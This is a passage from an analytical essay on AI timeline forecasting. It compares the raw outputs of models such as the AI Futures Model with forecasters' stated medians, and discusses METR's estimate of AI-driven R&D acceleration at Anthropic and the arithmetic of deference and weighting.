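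| 75% | 28 | August 2027 |
| 90% | 23 | March 2027 |

This assumes that the pace stays constant. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, and when they used the AI Futures Model to allow for this, the start of takeoff moved to mid-2028. The adjusted date is probably more realistic, but it is less useful as a check on the AI Futures Model because it partly depends on that model.

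The 65% is an average of very different results. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, the scenario predicted that scores would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central trajectory from the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error. The average also depends on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and got 58–66%. Combining the individual predictions directly, which they thought was a worse approach, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

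The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflects measures remote from real-world ability, such as benchmark scores and data center construction. AI's speedup of research, which drives the scenario's takeoff, was only 17% of the predicted level. The team pointed out in reply that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo explain the low speedup by saying that they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so the scenario had started from too high a figure. That makes the 17% less alarming as a measure of speed, but Second Thoughts is right that an average can hide a shortfall in the quantity that matters most.

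By August 2026 the estimate had risen to 70–90%, depending on the choice of measures and the method of averaging. Kokotajlo used 75%, which put AC in mid-2027. He had already decided to follow the model on AC, but he moved his median one month earlier because of the pace check, to November 2027, which implies that the model's date was about December. If "mid-2027" means August, as in the table, he moved a quarter of the way from the model's date to the scenario's, as if he had given the scenario a weight of 25%.

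### Turning checks into parts of the model

The August model gave revenue and coding uplift a formal role alongside time horizon. Each author weights the three methods, and the model combines the results into a mixture.

Lifland and colleagues gave uplift the most weight because they could say more clearly how much uplift AC would bring than what time horizon or revenue would accompany it. However, time horizon is easier to measure than uplift and tests coding more directly than revenue does.

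Suppose the three methods give these probabilities of arrival by the end of 2030:

| Method | Probability by the end of 2030 | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | 60% | 0.5 | 30 points |
| Time horizon | 40% | 0.3 | 12 points |
| Revenue | 50% | 0.2 | 10 points |
| **Mixture** | | | **52%** |

A reader who distrusts uplift can remove it and rescale the other two weights, which gives 44%. She could not have done this if the modeler had moved the date after looking at a revenue chart. The weights are still judgments, but anyone can reproduce the 52% from them, so the 52% belongs to the raw output.

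A mixture of three similar distributions is about as wide as each of them, so their agreement does not add confidence. Kokotajlo was more confident because his three dates in August agreed closely, and he had to add that extra confidence by hand.

### Predictions from inside the companies

Employees of AI companies see unreleased systems months before the public does. In April 2026, AI Futures Project reported that some company researchers it respected kept saying, in public and in private, that AI research would be automated sooner than the team expected. The team gave these predictions only a little weight because many other researchers had longer timelines.

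It argued for giving them some weight because, if nobody at the companies expected AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it would not arrive by then. The fact that some people there do expect it must therefore count slightly in favor. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% for AC by 2029. She thinks there is a 98% chance of hearing such predictions if AC is coming by then, and an 80% chance if it is not, because large companies always employ some optimists. Hearing the predictions raises her probability only to 55%, whereas hearing none would have lowered it to 9%.

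Employees also have reasons to be wrong in the same direction. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are more likely to join these companies, and their employers benefit when investors believe them. But company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than this suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that it would have been reasonable to assume that whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time would take six to 18 months.

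That rule is better than either believing the leaders or ignoring them, but it comes from one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone inclined to predict fast progress would have looked accurate. Applying the same factor to a prediction about events three years away gives a range of three to nine years, which is too wide to help much.

### Deference and its arithmetic

A forecaster's *independent impression* is what she believes based on her own evidence and reasoning. Her all-things-considered forecast may also take into account what other people believe. Deferring to them is often sensible, because a colleague may know something she does not and may be unable to explain all of it. But deference becomes a problem when someone later treats the resulting forecasts as independent.

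Suppose one forecaster's independent impression is a median of 2028 and another's is 2034. Each gives the other's view 30% weight:

0.7 × 2028 + 0.3 × 2034 = 2029.8

0.7 × 2034 + 0.3 × 2028 = 2032.2

The gap between their dates shrinks from 6 years to 2.4, although neither forecaster has learned anything new about AI. If they forget that the published dates already include deference and adjust again, the gap falls to about one year, and after a third round to under five months. Their average remains 2031. Someone who sees only the final dates would conclude that two experts had independently reached almost the same answer.

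When many forecasters defer to the same person, the average can also shift toward that person's view. If ten forecasters have independent impressions of 2034 and a well-known forecaster has one of 2028, the average is mid-2033. If each of the ten then gives the well-known forecaster's view 30% weight and he gives theirs none, the average of the published dates is late 2031. The weight of his view in the average rises from 9% to 36%.

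Deference to other forecasters can enter a model's raw output through its parameters, as it did with Kokotajlo's. The simple uplift extrapolation in the August update depends on how quickly coding uplift minus 1 doubles. Anthropic's employee surveys put uplift at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4, implying a doubling time of about two months. Part of the rise came from Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was above the company's long-term trend, and correcting for this gives 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used five months. Lifland and colleagues explain that he was partly deferring to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed that the doubling time was longer.

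With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the extrapolation would have put AC in November 2027 instead of May 2028. A reader who averages Kokotajlo's date from this calculation with Lifland's own date counts part of Lifland's opinion twice.

Some forecasters describe their views by reference to other people's. In the comments under AI Futures Project's April update, one placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland. After looking more closely at his numbers, he decided he was close to Lifland on both AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), and said his views were not very stable on reflection. Writing down an independent impression before reading anyone else's dates makes this kind of drift easier to notice.

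### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

In November 2026, an outside report influenced the AI Futures team more than any of these checks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that few outsiders had seen. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. They also reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and Anthropic's use of AI.

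The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR compared the growth in scores since October 2025 with the growth between March 2024 and October 2025. The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

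When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index understated the earlier models, some of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

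Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed the report, later argued that METR had not ruled out another likely cause. Companies use computing power for experiments as well as training, and more experiments could speed up research even if AI helped no more than before. His point weakens the 80% figure more than it weakens the finding that progress has accelerated.

### How to use evidence that nobody else can check

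Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warns that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to decide how much to trust the conclusions without seeing the main evidence for them.

A reader should not count METR's overall estimate and the benchmark measurement as two pieces of evidence, because METR had already used the measurement in reaching the estimate. The two figures are close, 2 and 1.9, so the private evidence does not seem to have moved METR far from what the public data showed, though it may have made METR more confident in that figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets the report as implying that the full case is stronger than the public one. That is possible, but a reader who adjusts further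 for it is relying on a guess about documents she has not read.

Private access can still add information that company statements leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The public statement was equally consistent with a speedup of 1.3, so a forecaster relying on it could easily have chosen a number that was much too low.

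Mowshowitz was surprised that the report surprised anyone, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He argues that people who changed their forecasts sharply in November should have done so earlier. His criticism is reasonable for those who had given company statements no weight. But METR took no payment from Anthropic and had different incentives, so its agreement with the company was stronger evidence than another company statement would have been.

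### The November 2026 update

Lifland and colleagues published a response five days after METR's report, estimating that the report implied AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Simple arithmetic gives about the same figure, since progress at 1.9 times the old rate is 0.9 above it, and attributing 80% of that excess to AI gives a speedup of 1.72. With the same 80% share, METR's looser range of 1.3 to 3 gives speedups of about 1.2 to 2.6, and the estimate of 1.4 for all developers gives about 1.3.

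This 1.7 refers to overall progress. Greenblatt had privately given the same number earlier in the year for research labor, which is a much smaller effect because researchers who work 1.7 times as fast still have to share the same computing power. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected overall progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In the AI Futures Model, the probability of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, which gave the fastest progress.

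The team used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive:

| Method | SAR date | Main input or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only rollouts that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress continues |
| Growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 | For December, employees' reports of uplift are accurate |
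| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's graph of how far AI does its research tasks |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone is enough for runaway progress |
| Exponential extrapolation of labor uplift | Mid-2028 | Employees' reports of uplift |

The six dates differ partly because the extrapolations of research taste, automation levels and labor uplift leave out the further acceleration that automation would bring. Their dates should therefore be too late if their inputs are right. The filtered model includes this acceleration, and its surviving rollouts also start from a high level of research taste, typically that of a median human researcher in September 2026. Before averaging the six dates, a forecaster would do better to account for these differences by moving the three simple extrapolations earlier, and then moving the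 labor date later again if she thinks employees exaggerate.

The filter has its own problem, because it treats METR's estimate as certain. The model assigned a probability of about 4% to a speedup of at least 1.7. Suppose METR was ten times as likely to report its estimate if the speedup was really that large as if it was smaller. A forecaster who believed the model would raise her probability from 4% to 29%, whereas the filter raises it to 100%. If she distrusted the model and started at 20%, she would reach 71%. The filter also discards the model's probabilities for the present speedup but keeps its equations for the future, although the unexpected speedup was evidence against both.

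Adding a requirement for a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 gives later dates, because most rollouts that reach 1.7 in November were below 1.2 in May and grew faster in between. The result is sensitive to the May figure, which is also uncertain.

None of the authors simply adopted one of these dates. All judged SAR likely to arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their medians fall within that year. In August, the earliest forecast in the group was Kokotajlo's, which gave SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors cite many sources of evidence for moving their forecasts earlier, the biggest being METR's report.

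Others moved less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the probability of SAR in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and worried that some people were overreacting. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028. His disagreement with the team is smaller than the contrast between "likely" and "under 50%" suggests, because forecasts of, say, 55% and 45% are nearly the same.

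### When agreement is real support

Agreement between methods is good evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose each of *n* methods has a typical error of σ years, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average is

σ × √((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

If four methods each have a typical error of one year and their errors are uncorrelated, their average is typically off by about six months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is typically off by 10.6 months, hardly better than a single method. Adding more methods with the same correlation cannot bring this below ten months.

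Nobody has measured the correlation for timeline methods, but a forecaster can look for a single mistake that would move all the dates in the same direction. The three August methods, for example, share the model's growth in effective compute, and Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them. He says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head. That is some protection against steering the methods toward the same answer, but his general optimism or pessimism could still affect every guess.

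He also saw the scenario-pace check as agreeing with these three methods. It adds less than a fourth independent method would, because the pace is an average that includes time horizons, revenue and uplift, and because he helped write the scenario. The check also didn't predict later progress. In August progress seemed to be behind *AI 2027*, but in November Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup was five months ahead of the scenario.

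Sometimes the shared input is easy to see. Mowshowitz quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data on automated research, which puts AI close to full automation by the end of 2027. Todd says this agrees with other methods. The AI Futures team's extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels also gives late 2027. Two forecasts that extend the same company's data should give similar dates, so their agreement mainly confirms that the arithmetic is right.

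Employees' reports are another shared input, affecting the labor extrapolation, one version of the ECI method and Kokotajlo's August parameters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the April survey's question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) similarly thought an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. If employees overestimate their speedup, all the dates based on their answers are too early.

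The November labor and automation extrapolations use Anthropic's own reports rather than METR's number, so their rough agreement with the other methods gives some support to a date around 2027 or 2028. But almost all the new data came from one company. Similar measurements inside a second company would be a much better test than a seventh calculation from Anthropic's data, particularly because the estimated acceleration drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

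## How far stated forecasts depart from model output, and what this does to disagreement

Few modelers publish both a model's output and their own forecast for the same milestone at the same time, and most who do belong to the team behind the AI Futures Model. There are too few of these pairs to estimate the size of a typical adjustment, but enough to check whether adjusting brings two forecasters closer together, as one might expect if both are correcting errors in the same model.

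### The published pairs

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Raw median | Stated median | Change | Change in time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | 2052 | About 2050 | Roughly none | Roughly none |
| Lifland, April 2025 | SC | December 2028 | 2030 | 1.5 years later | +40% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | AC | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 | 1.5 years later | +33% |
| Lifland, January 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 | 1.5 years earlier | −14% |
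| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Late 2029 | None | None |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | AC | About December 2027 | November 2027 | 1 month earlier | −6% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | AC | About August 2028 (estimate) | January 2029 | About 4 months later | About +20% |
| Lifland, August 2026 | AC | Before January 2030 | January 2030 | Later | – |

Halstead's raw median is an estimate from his other figures. Lifland and colleagues put his stated 10th percentile at January 2027 and his stated median at January 2029. His stated probability for January 2030 is 0.86 times the model's. If the same ratio holds for earlier dates, the model reached 50% when his stated forecast was at 43%. Linear interpolation between his stated 10th percentile and median puts that at about August 2028.

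The stated median is later than the model's in four of the eight cases, earlier in two, and the same in two. Seven of the cases come from three colleagues working on closely related models, and four come from Lifland alone, so these counts are poor evidence about modelers in general. Within the team, the direction of the adjustment depends on the forecaster and the milestone. Lifland moved his coding date later all three times, while Kokotajlo kept his unchanged once and moved it earlier by only a month once. Lifland moved his TED-AI date earlier because he thought the modeled takeoff was too slow.

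A stated forecast can also match the model's output because several adjustments cancel out. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's intuition favored an earlier date, while his wish to be cautious favored a later one. He wrote in AI Futures Project's announcement that he also had private information that pushed him towards somewhat shorter timelines. He planned to return to this in one to three months.

The size of an adjustment can depend on which output the forecaster starts from. AI Futures Project reports that the two variants of the April 2025 model gave SC medians of 2027 and 2028. Measured from the middle of 2027, Lifland's adjustment was three years instead of one and a half, and it more than doubled the remaining time until SC.

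Even so, some choices inside the models shift the dates much more than these adjustments do. When Kokotajlo made time horizons grow exponentially instead of superexponentially and kept his other parameters fixed, the model put AC five years later, in 2034. Every adjustment in the table is less than half that size. With a doubling time of about four months, which fits more recent AI systems, the exponential version gave 2030.

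### Changes that are not adjustments

Cotra's 2022 update moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, which cut the time remaining by roughly a third. Epoch AI treats the new forecast as a product of the same model, though the change looks like a much bigger adjustment than any of those above. The reasons it lists for her update include a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI, which changes the milestone, and a higher probability that scaling up deep learning will get there, which changes the weights in the model. To find out how much of the ten-year shift came from judgment on top of these changes, a reader would need the model's median with only the inputs changed.

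Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff report for Open Philanthropy estimates the increase in effective compute needed to get from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. With the parameters he chose, the model put AGI in 2040, according to AI Futures Project. Quoting this raw output as Davidson's forecast assumes that he made no subjective adjustment to it. Newer data on compute and algorithms have since moved the output about ten years earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s, without any subjective adjustment.

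Epoch AI's Direct Approach model had a default median of 2036. Epoch says the model's outputs illustrate what "well-informed extrapolative models" predict, and likewise asks readers not to treat them as its authors' all-things-considered views.

In 2021 Karnofsky, an informed reader of Cotra's model, put his median at about 2060, eight years later than the model's 2052. That added about a quarter to the time remaining, but the difference in probability was smaller. A straight line between the model's figures for 2050 and 2100 gives about 53% by 2060, three points above his 50%. His two-in-three chance by 2100 was 11 points below the model's. When a distribution is this flat, a small disagreement about probability produces a disagreement of many years about the median.

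Comparisons between stated forecasts and model output should use only dates for which the forecaster gave a number. Epoch AI fitted a curve to Karnofsky's figures for 2060 and 2100, and the curve gives a 24% chance by 2030. Karnofsky had said only that the chance by 2036 was more than 10%, and Epoch AI cautions that its fit probably misses important parts of what he believed. Epoch AI's figure of 97% by 2100 for Cotra's 2022 forecast is also suspect, since her 2020 model could not go above 90% for this century.

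### The gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland

Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same equations with different parameters, so their forecasts are the best available test of how adjustment affects disagreement. In December 2025, their modeled AC medians were about a year apart. After adjustment, the medians were two and a half years apart, because Lifland moved his later and Kokotajlo did not.

| AC medians | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years | Lifland's wait divided by Kokotajlo's |
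|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, raw | Late 2029 | Late 2030 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
| December 2025, stated | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| April 2026, stated | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| August 2026, stated | November 2027 | January 2030 | 2.2 | 2.7 |

These figures are approximate because they come from phrases like "late 2029". The April update from AI Futures Project gives Lifland's earlier median as early 2032, not mid-2032, which would make the December gap a little over two years, still about twice the raw gap.

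The August adjustments also widened the gap between Kokotajlo and Lifland. Kokotajlo's stated forecast was a month earlier than the model's and Lifland's was later, which left them 26 months apart. Halstead's median lay between theirs, and his adjustment moved him further from Kokotajlo, from a gap of roughly nine months to one of 14.

Adjustment may have had the opposite effect on TED-AI. In January 2026 the stated medians were December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland, about four years apart. Lifland had moved his about a year and a half earlier, from a raw median of about mid-2036. Kokotajlo had made his takeoff faster as well, so his raw median was probably later than December 2030. Adjustment narrowed the gap if that raw median was earlier than about mid-2032 and widened it if it was later.

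With Lifland's parameters, the model's median time from AC to superintelligence was about five years, but his stated median was two years, close to Kokotajlo's year and a half. By early 2026 they therefore no longer disagreed much about the length of takeoff. Most of the four-year gap between their TED-AI dates came from when they expected takeoff to start and how much longer Lifland thought it might last in bad cases.

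The record of AGI medians that AI Futures Project has compiled goes back further, although Lifland's early figures are for transformative AI rather than TED-AI:

| Date | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | 8 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 |
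| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | 4 |

Nearly all of the convergence came from Lifland changing his forecast, and most of it happened before the two men shared a model. In 2021 his forecast was roughly the same as Karnofsky's, and he was discounting short timelines because he thought people who go into AI safety are inclined to believe in them. He attributes the convergence to progress being faster than he had expected, probably to thinking more about Cotra's update, and to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

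Working on a common model then narrowed the gap between Lifland and Kokotajlo from eight years to three. Early versions gave dates sooner than Lifland expected, so he moved his forecast earlier. Kokotajlo pushed his back a year in February 2025, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing for the model, though he suspected that his intuitions had already shifted. The gap widened again when the team corrected the April 2025 model and then replaced it, because the two drew different lessons from the output. Lifland's median moved four years later and Kokotajlo's only about two.

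In the comments on the August 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues, a reader pointed out that the two forecasts had not converged further, even though Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was less than two and a half years away. The reader added that the ratio between the waiting times had been growing for a couple of years. Lifland answered that a ratio exaggerates the difference when both dates are near, since medians of one day and ten days would call for much the same actions. He also rejected the difference in years as a measure, because the gap between half a year and a year and a half matters more than the gap between 10.5 and 11.5 years. He wanted something in between, and agreed that the situation was "somewhat concerning". A teammate replied that they felt increasing angst about it and that the group should discuss it more. Another commenter thought forecasters should feel no pressure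 to conform.

For most decisions, the difference in probability by a relevant date is a better measure than either. In August, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for AC was April 2030, so he gave it close to a 90% chance by January 2030. Halstead gave it 60% and Lifland 50%. Their 10th percentiles were all in the first half of 2027, within five months of each other, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070. They would have agreed about whether to prepare for AC in 2027, but disagreed sharply about whether to prepare for not having it by 2035.

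### When adjustments narrow a disagreement

For a group of forecasters, the *variance* of their medians is the average squared distance from the group's mean. Each stated median is a raw median plus an adjustment, so

Var(stated) = Var(raw) + Var(adjustment) + 2 × Cov(raw, adjustment)

The covariance between raw medians and adjustments is positive if people with later raw medians add more delay, and negative if they add less delay or move their forecasts earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's raw AC medians were each half a year from their mean, a variance of 0.25. Their adjustments of 0 and 1.5 years were each 0.75 years from the mean adjustment, a variance of 0.56. The covariance was 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. Adding the two variances and twice the covariance gives a variance of 1.56 for the stated medians, so each was 1.25 years from their mean and the gap between them was 2.5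 years.

If Kokotajlo, rather than Lifland, had added a year and a half, the covariance would have been −0.375 and the total variance 0.06. The stated medians would have been six months apart, with Lifland's earlier.

Adjustments narrow the spread of forecasts only when their covariance with the raw medians is below minus half the variance of the adjustments. If the adjustments have the same standard deviation across forecasters as the raw medians, the correlation between the two has to be below −0.5. If they have half the standard deviation, it has to be below −0.25. Adjustments uncorrelated with the raw medians always widen the spread, raising the standard deviation of the forecasts by about 41% in the first case and about 12% in the second.

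The form of the adjustment affects the covariance. If everyone adds the same number of years, the gap between forecasts stays the same. If everyone lengthens the wait by a third, waits of four and five years become 5.3 and 6.7, and the gap grows by a third even though both forecasters made the same correction. A maximum length can narrow the gap. If one forecaster's takeoff lasts eight years and another's three, a five-year maximum shortens only the longer one and cuts the difference from five years to two. Lifland's correction for AI-run chip production resembles a maximum because it mostly affects slow takeoffs. This is why it moved his forecast towards Kokotajlo's on TED-AI, while his correction for unknown errors moved it away on AC.

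A positive covariance is plausible when the adjustments are for unknown errors. Someone who suspects that technology usually takes longer than planned will tend to choose cautious parameters and then add a margin for what the model has missed. Someone who trusts fast trends will do neither. The same temperament then affects both the parameters and the adjustment, which pushes the stated forecasts further apart than the raw ones. Two or three people are too few to show that this is common, but it fits what Lifland and Kokotajlo did with AC.

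### A shared prior and personal discounts

When two people mix their models with the same prior and give the model the same weight *w*, the difference between their probabilities for any date shrinks to *w* times what it was, because the prior adds the same amount to both. Their medians can still move apart.

Suppose an early forecaster's model produces the running example, and a late forecaster's model gives 10% by the end of 2028, 25% by 2030, 55% by 2035 and 80% by 2050. Both accept the running example's original prior, which gives 20% by 2035. The results depend on how much each of them trusts the model:

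| Weight on the model | Early forecaster's median | Late forecaster's median | Gap in years | Difference in probability by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 for both (raw output) | End of 2030 | March 2035 | 4.2 | 25 points |
| 0.8 for both | Mid-2032 | March 2037 | 4.7 | 20 points |
| 0.9 early, 0.6 late | September 2031 | Spring 2041 | 9.7 | 33 points |
| 0.6 early, 0.9 late | August 2034 | September 2035 | 1.1 | 4.5 points |

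With a weight of 0.8 for both forecasters, the share of probability their distributions have in common rises from 75% to 80%, counting everything after 2050 together. But their medians move half a year further apart. The late forecaster's median is now after 2035, where her distribution accumulates probability very slowly, so the same loss of probability delays her median more than it delays the early forecaster's.

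In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo both widened their distributions, so their forecasts may have come to overlap more even though the gap between their AC medians more than doubled. The medians alone would suggest that adjustment increased their disagreement, although comparing their probabilities for each year might suggest that it decreased.

In the rows with unequal weights, both forecasters still use the same prior, but the gap between their medians ranges from one year to almost ten, depending on who discounts her model more. To settle their disagreement, they should therefore compare weights first. Arguing about the model's parameters can remove at most the 4.2-year gap in the raw output.

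### Tournament forecasts in Epoch AI's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Forecasters predicted some of the quantities that timeline models use as inputs, and later answered a direct question about AI's arrival. About a third of the experts who answered the questions used here came from fields other than AI or existential risk. Rose Hadshar and the institute then put the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress into the Direct Approach model and left its other inputs unchanged.

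| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress, orders of magnitude a year | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.2 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Growth in that cost per year | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Model's median for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's probability by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
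| Their direct answer for 2070 | – | 3.75% | 16% |

Different inputs for spending growth contributed most to the gap between the outputs. The top of the superforecasters' range was 11% a year, well below the 34% at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Some of the research behind Epoch AI's inputs was published only after the tournament closed.

The difference between the last two rows is the implicit adjustment. For both the superforecasters and the experts, the direct answer was 49 points below what the model produced from their own inputs. If these answers were weighted averages of the model's output and a prior, the superforecasters gave the model a weight of at most 7%, since 3.75% is about 7% of 53%, and the experts gave it at most 25%. The weights would be lower if their priors were above zero.

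Differences over the inputs that the tournament covered account for less than a third of the disagreement. Epoch AI's default output for 2070 was 72 points above the superforecasters' direct answer, and replacing the defaults with the superforecasters' inputs removes 23 of those points. For the experts, the same change removes 11 of 60 points. The rest comes from inputs the tournament did not cover, doubts about the model, or a different view of how the model's milestone would affect the economy.

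Superforecasters and experts differed by about 12 percentage points both in the model's output (53% against 65%) and in their direct answers (3.75% against 16%). A gap of that size matters more near zero, where it can be the difference between dismissing an outcome and planning for it. The experts' odds were 1.65 times the superforecasters' in the model's output, but almost five times theirs in the direct answers.

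None of these forecasters said that they were adjusting a model, and the two questions differed slightly. For the direct answer, transformative AI meant annual world output more than 15% above the highest of any earlier year. A forecaster could expect machines that write like scientists by 2070 and still think that laws, factories and consumers would keep growth below 15%. The wording of such questions can shift forecasts more than any adjustment in the AI Futures team's record. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of every occupation.

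The direct answers are also rough. In the main part of the tournament, the superforecasters' median for the same kind of growth by 2100 was 2.75%, lower than the 3.75% they later gave for the earlier date of 2070. Those who completed the later survey had the same 2.75% median in the main part, so a change in respondents does not explain the difference. The model's results also vary between runs. Hadshar and the institute averaged five runs and left out three results after 2100 that they attributed to a glitch. Neither problem is nearly large enough to account for the 49-point gap.

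Forecasters can agree about measurable trends and still disagree about dates. In a survey reviewed in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. But the review points out that someone can also have long timelines because they think benchmarks poorly measure progress towards human-level AI. It calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company with longer timelines. More benchmark data would do little to resolve that kind of disagreement.

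### Epoch AI's weights on models and judgment

Epoch AI's literature review compares published models with forecasts made without an explicit model. Epoch staff weighted the models by how likely each was to be essentially accurate, and the forecasts by how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated.

| Forecast | Weight within its group | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
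| Cotra's biological anchors | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions in economic growth | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Count of major AI insights | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| *Models combined* | | 27% | 2089 |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
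| Metaculus, a forecasting website | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra, 2022 | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| *Judgments combined* | | 57% | 2045 |

The judgment-based forecasts here give much earlier dates than the models, whereas Lifland's adjustment to AC and the tournament forecasters' judgments went in the other direction. Different people produced the judgments and the models, so the 44-year gap between the combined medians is not an adjustment. The models' median is late mainly because almost half the weight went to three models that rely on historical base rates or past rates of discovery and give at most an 11% chance of AI by 2050. The combined judgments are only seven years earlier than Cotra's model alone.

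Epoch AI averaged probabilities for the models but odds for the judgment-based forecasts. This difference in method explains little of the gap between the two groups. Averaging the judgment-based probabilities using the published weights still gives 57% by 2050, and combining the models' odds gives about 24%.

The judgments also agree far more closely than the models do, with medians that span 21 years rather than more than nine centuries. This does not show that judgment resolved the models' differences. Few people have ever believed the model that counts only insights, so its date exaggerates the disagreement among actual forecasters. The judges had also read much of the same work. Karnofsky drew on several of the models, and Cotra's forecast came from her own. Samotsvety moved to much earlier dates between two versions of its forecast, in large part because its members shifted their trust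 from models based on historical base rates to models of AI's inputs, although the models themselves had not changed.

The choice of weights is itself a source of disagreement. Of three Epoch AI respondents, one gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight and Davidson's 8%. Another gave them 42% and 50%. Applied to the outputs in the table, the first set of weights gives a probability of about 41% by 2050 and a median in the late 2060s. The second gives 26% and a median after 2100. Both respondents weighted the same outputs and set no parameters of their own, so the difference comes entirely from the weights. Epoch AI warned that the weights express relative trust in the models, not anyone's complete view of when AI will arrive.

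### The November 2026 forecasts

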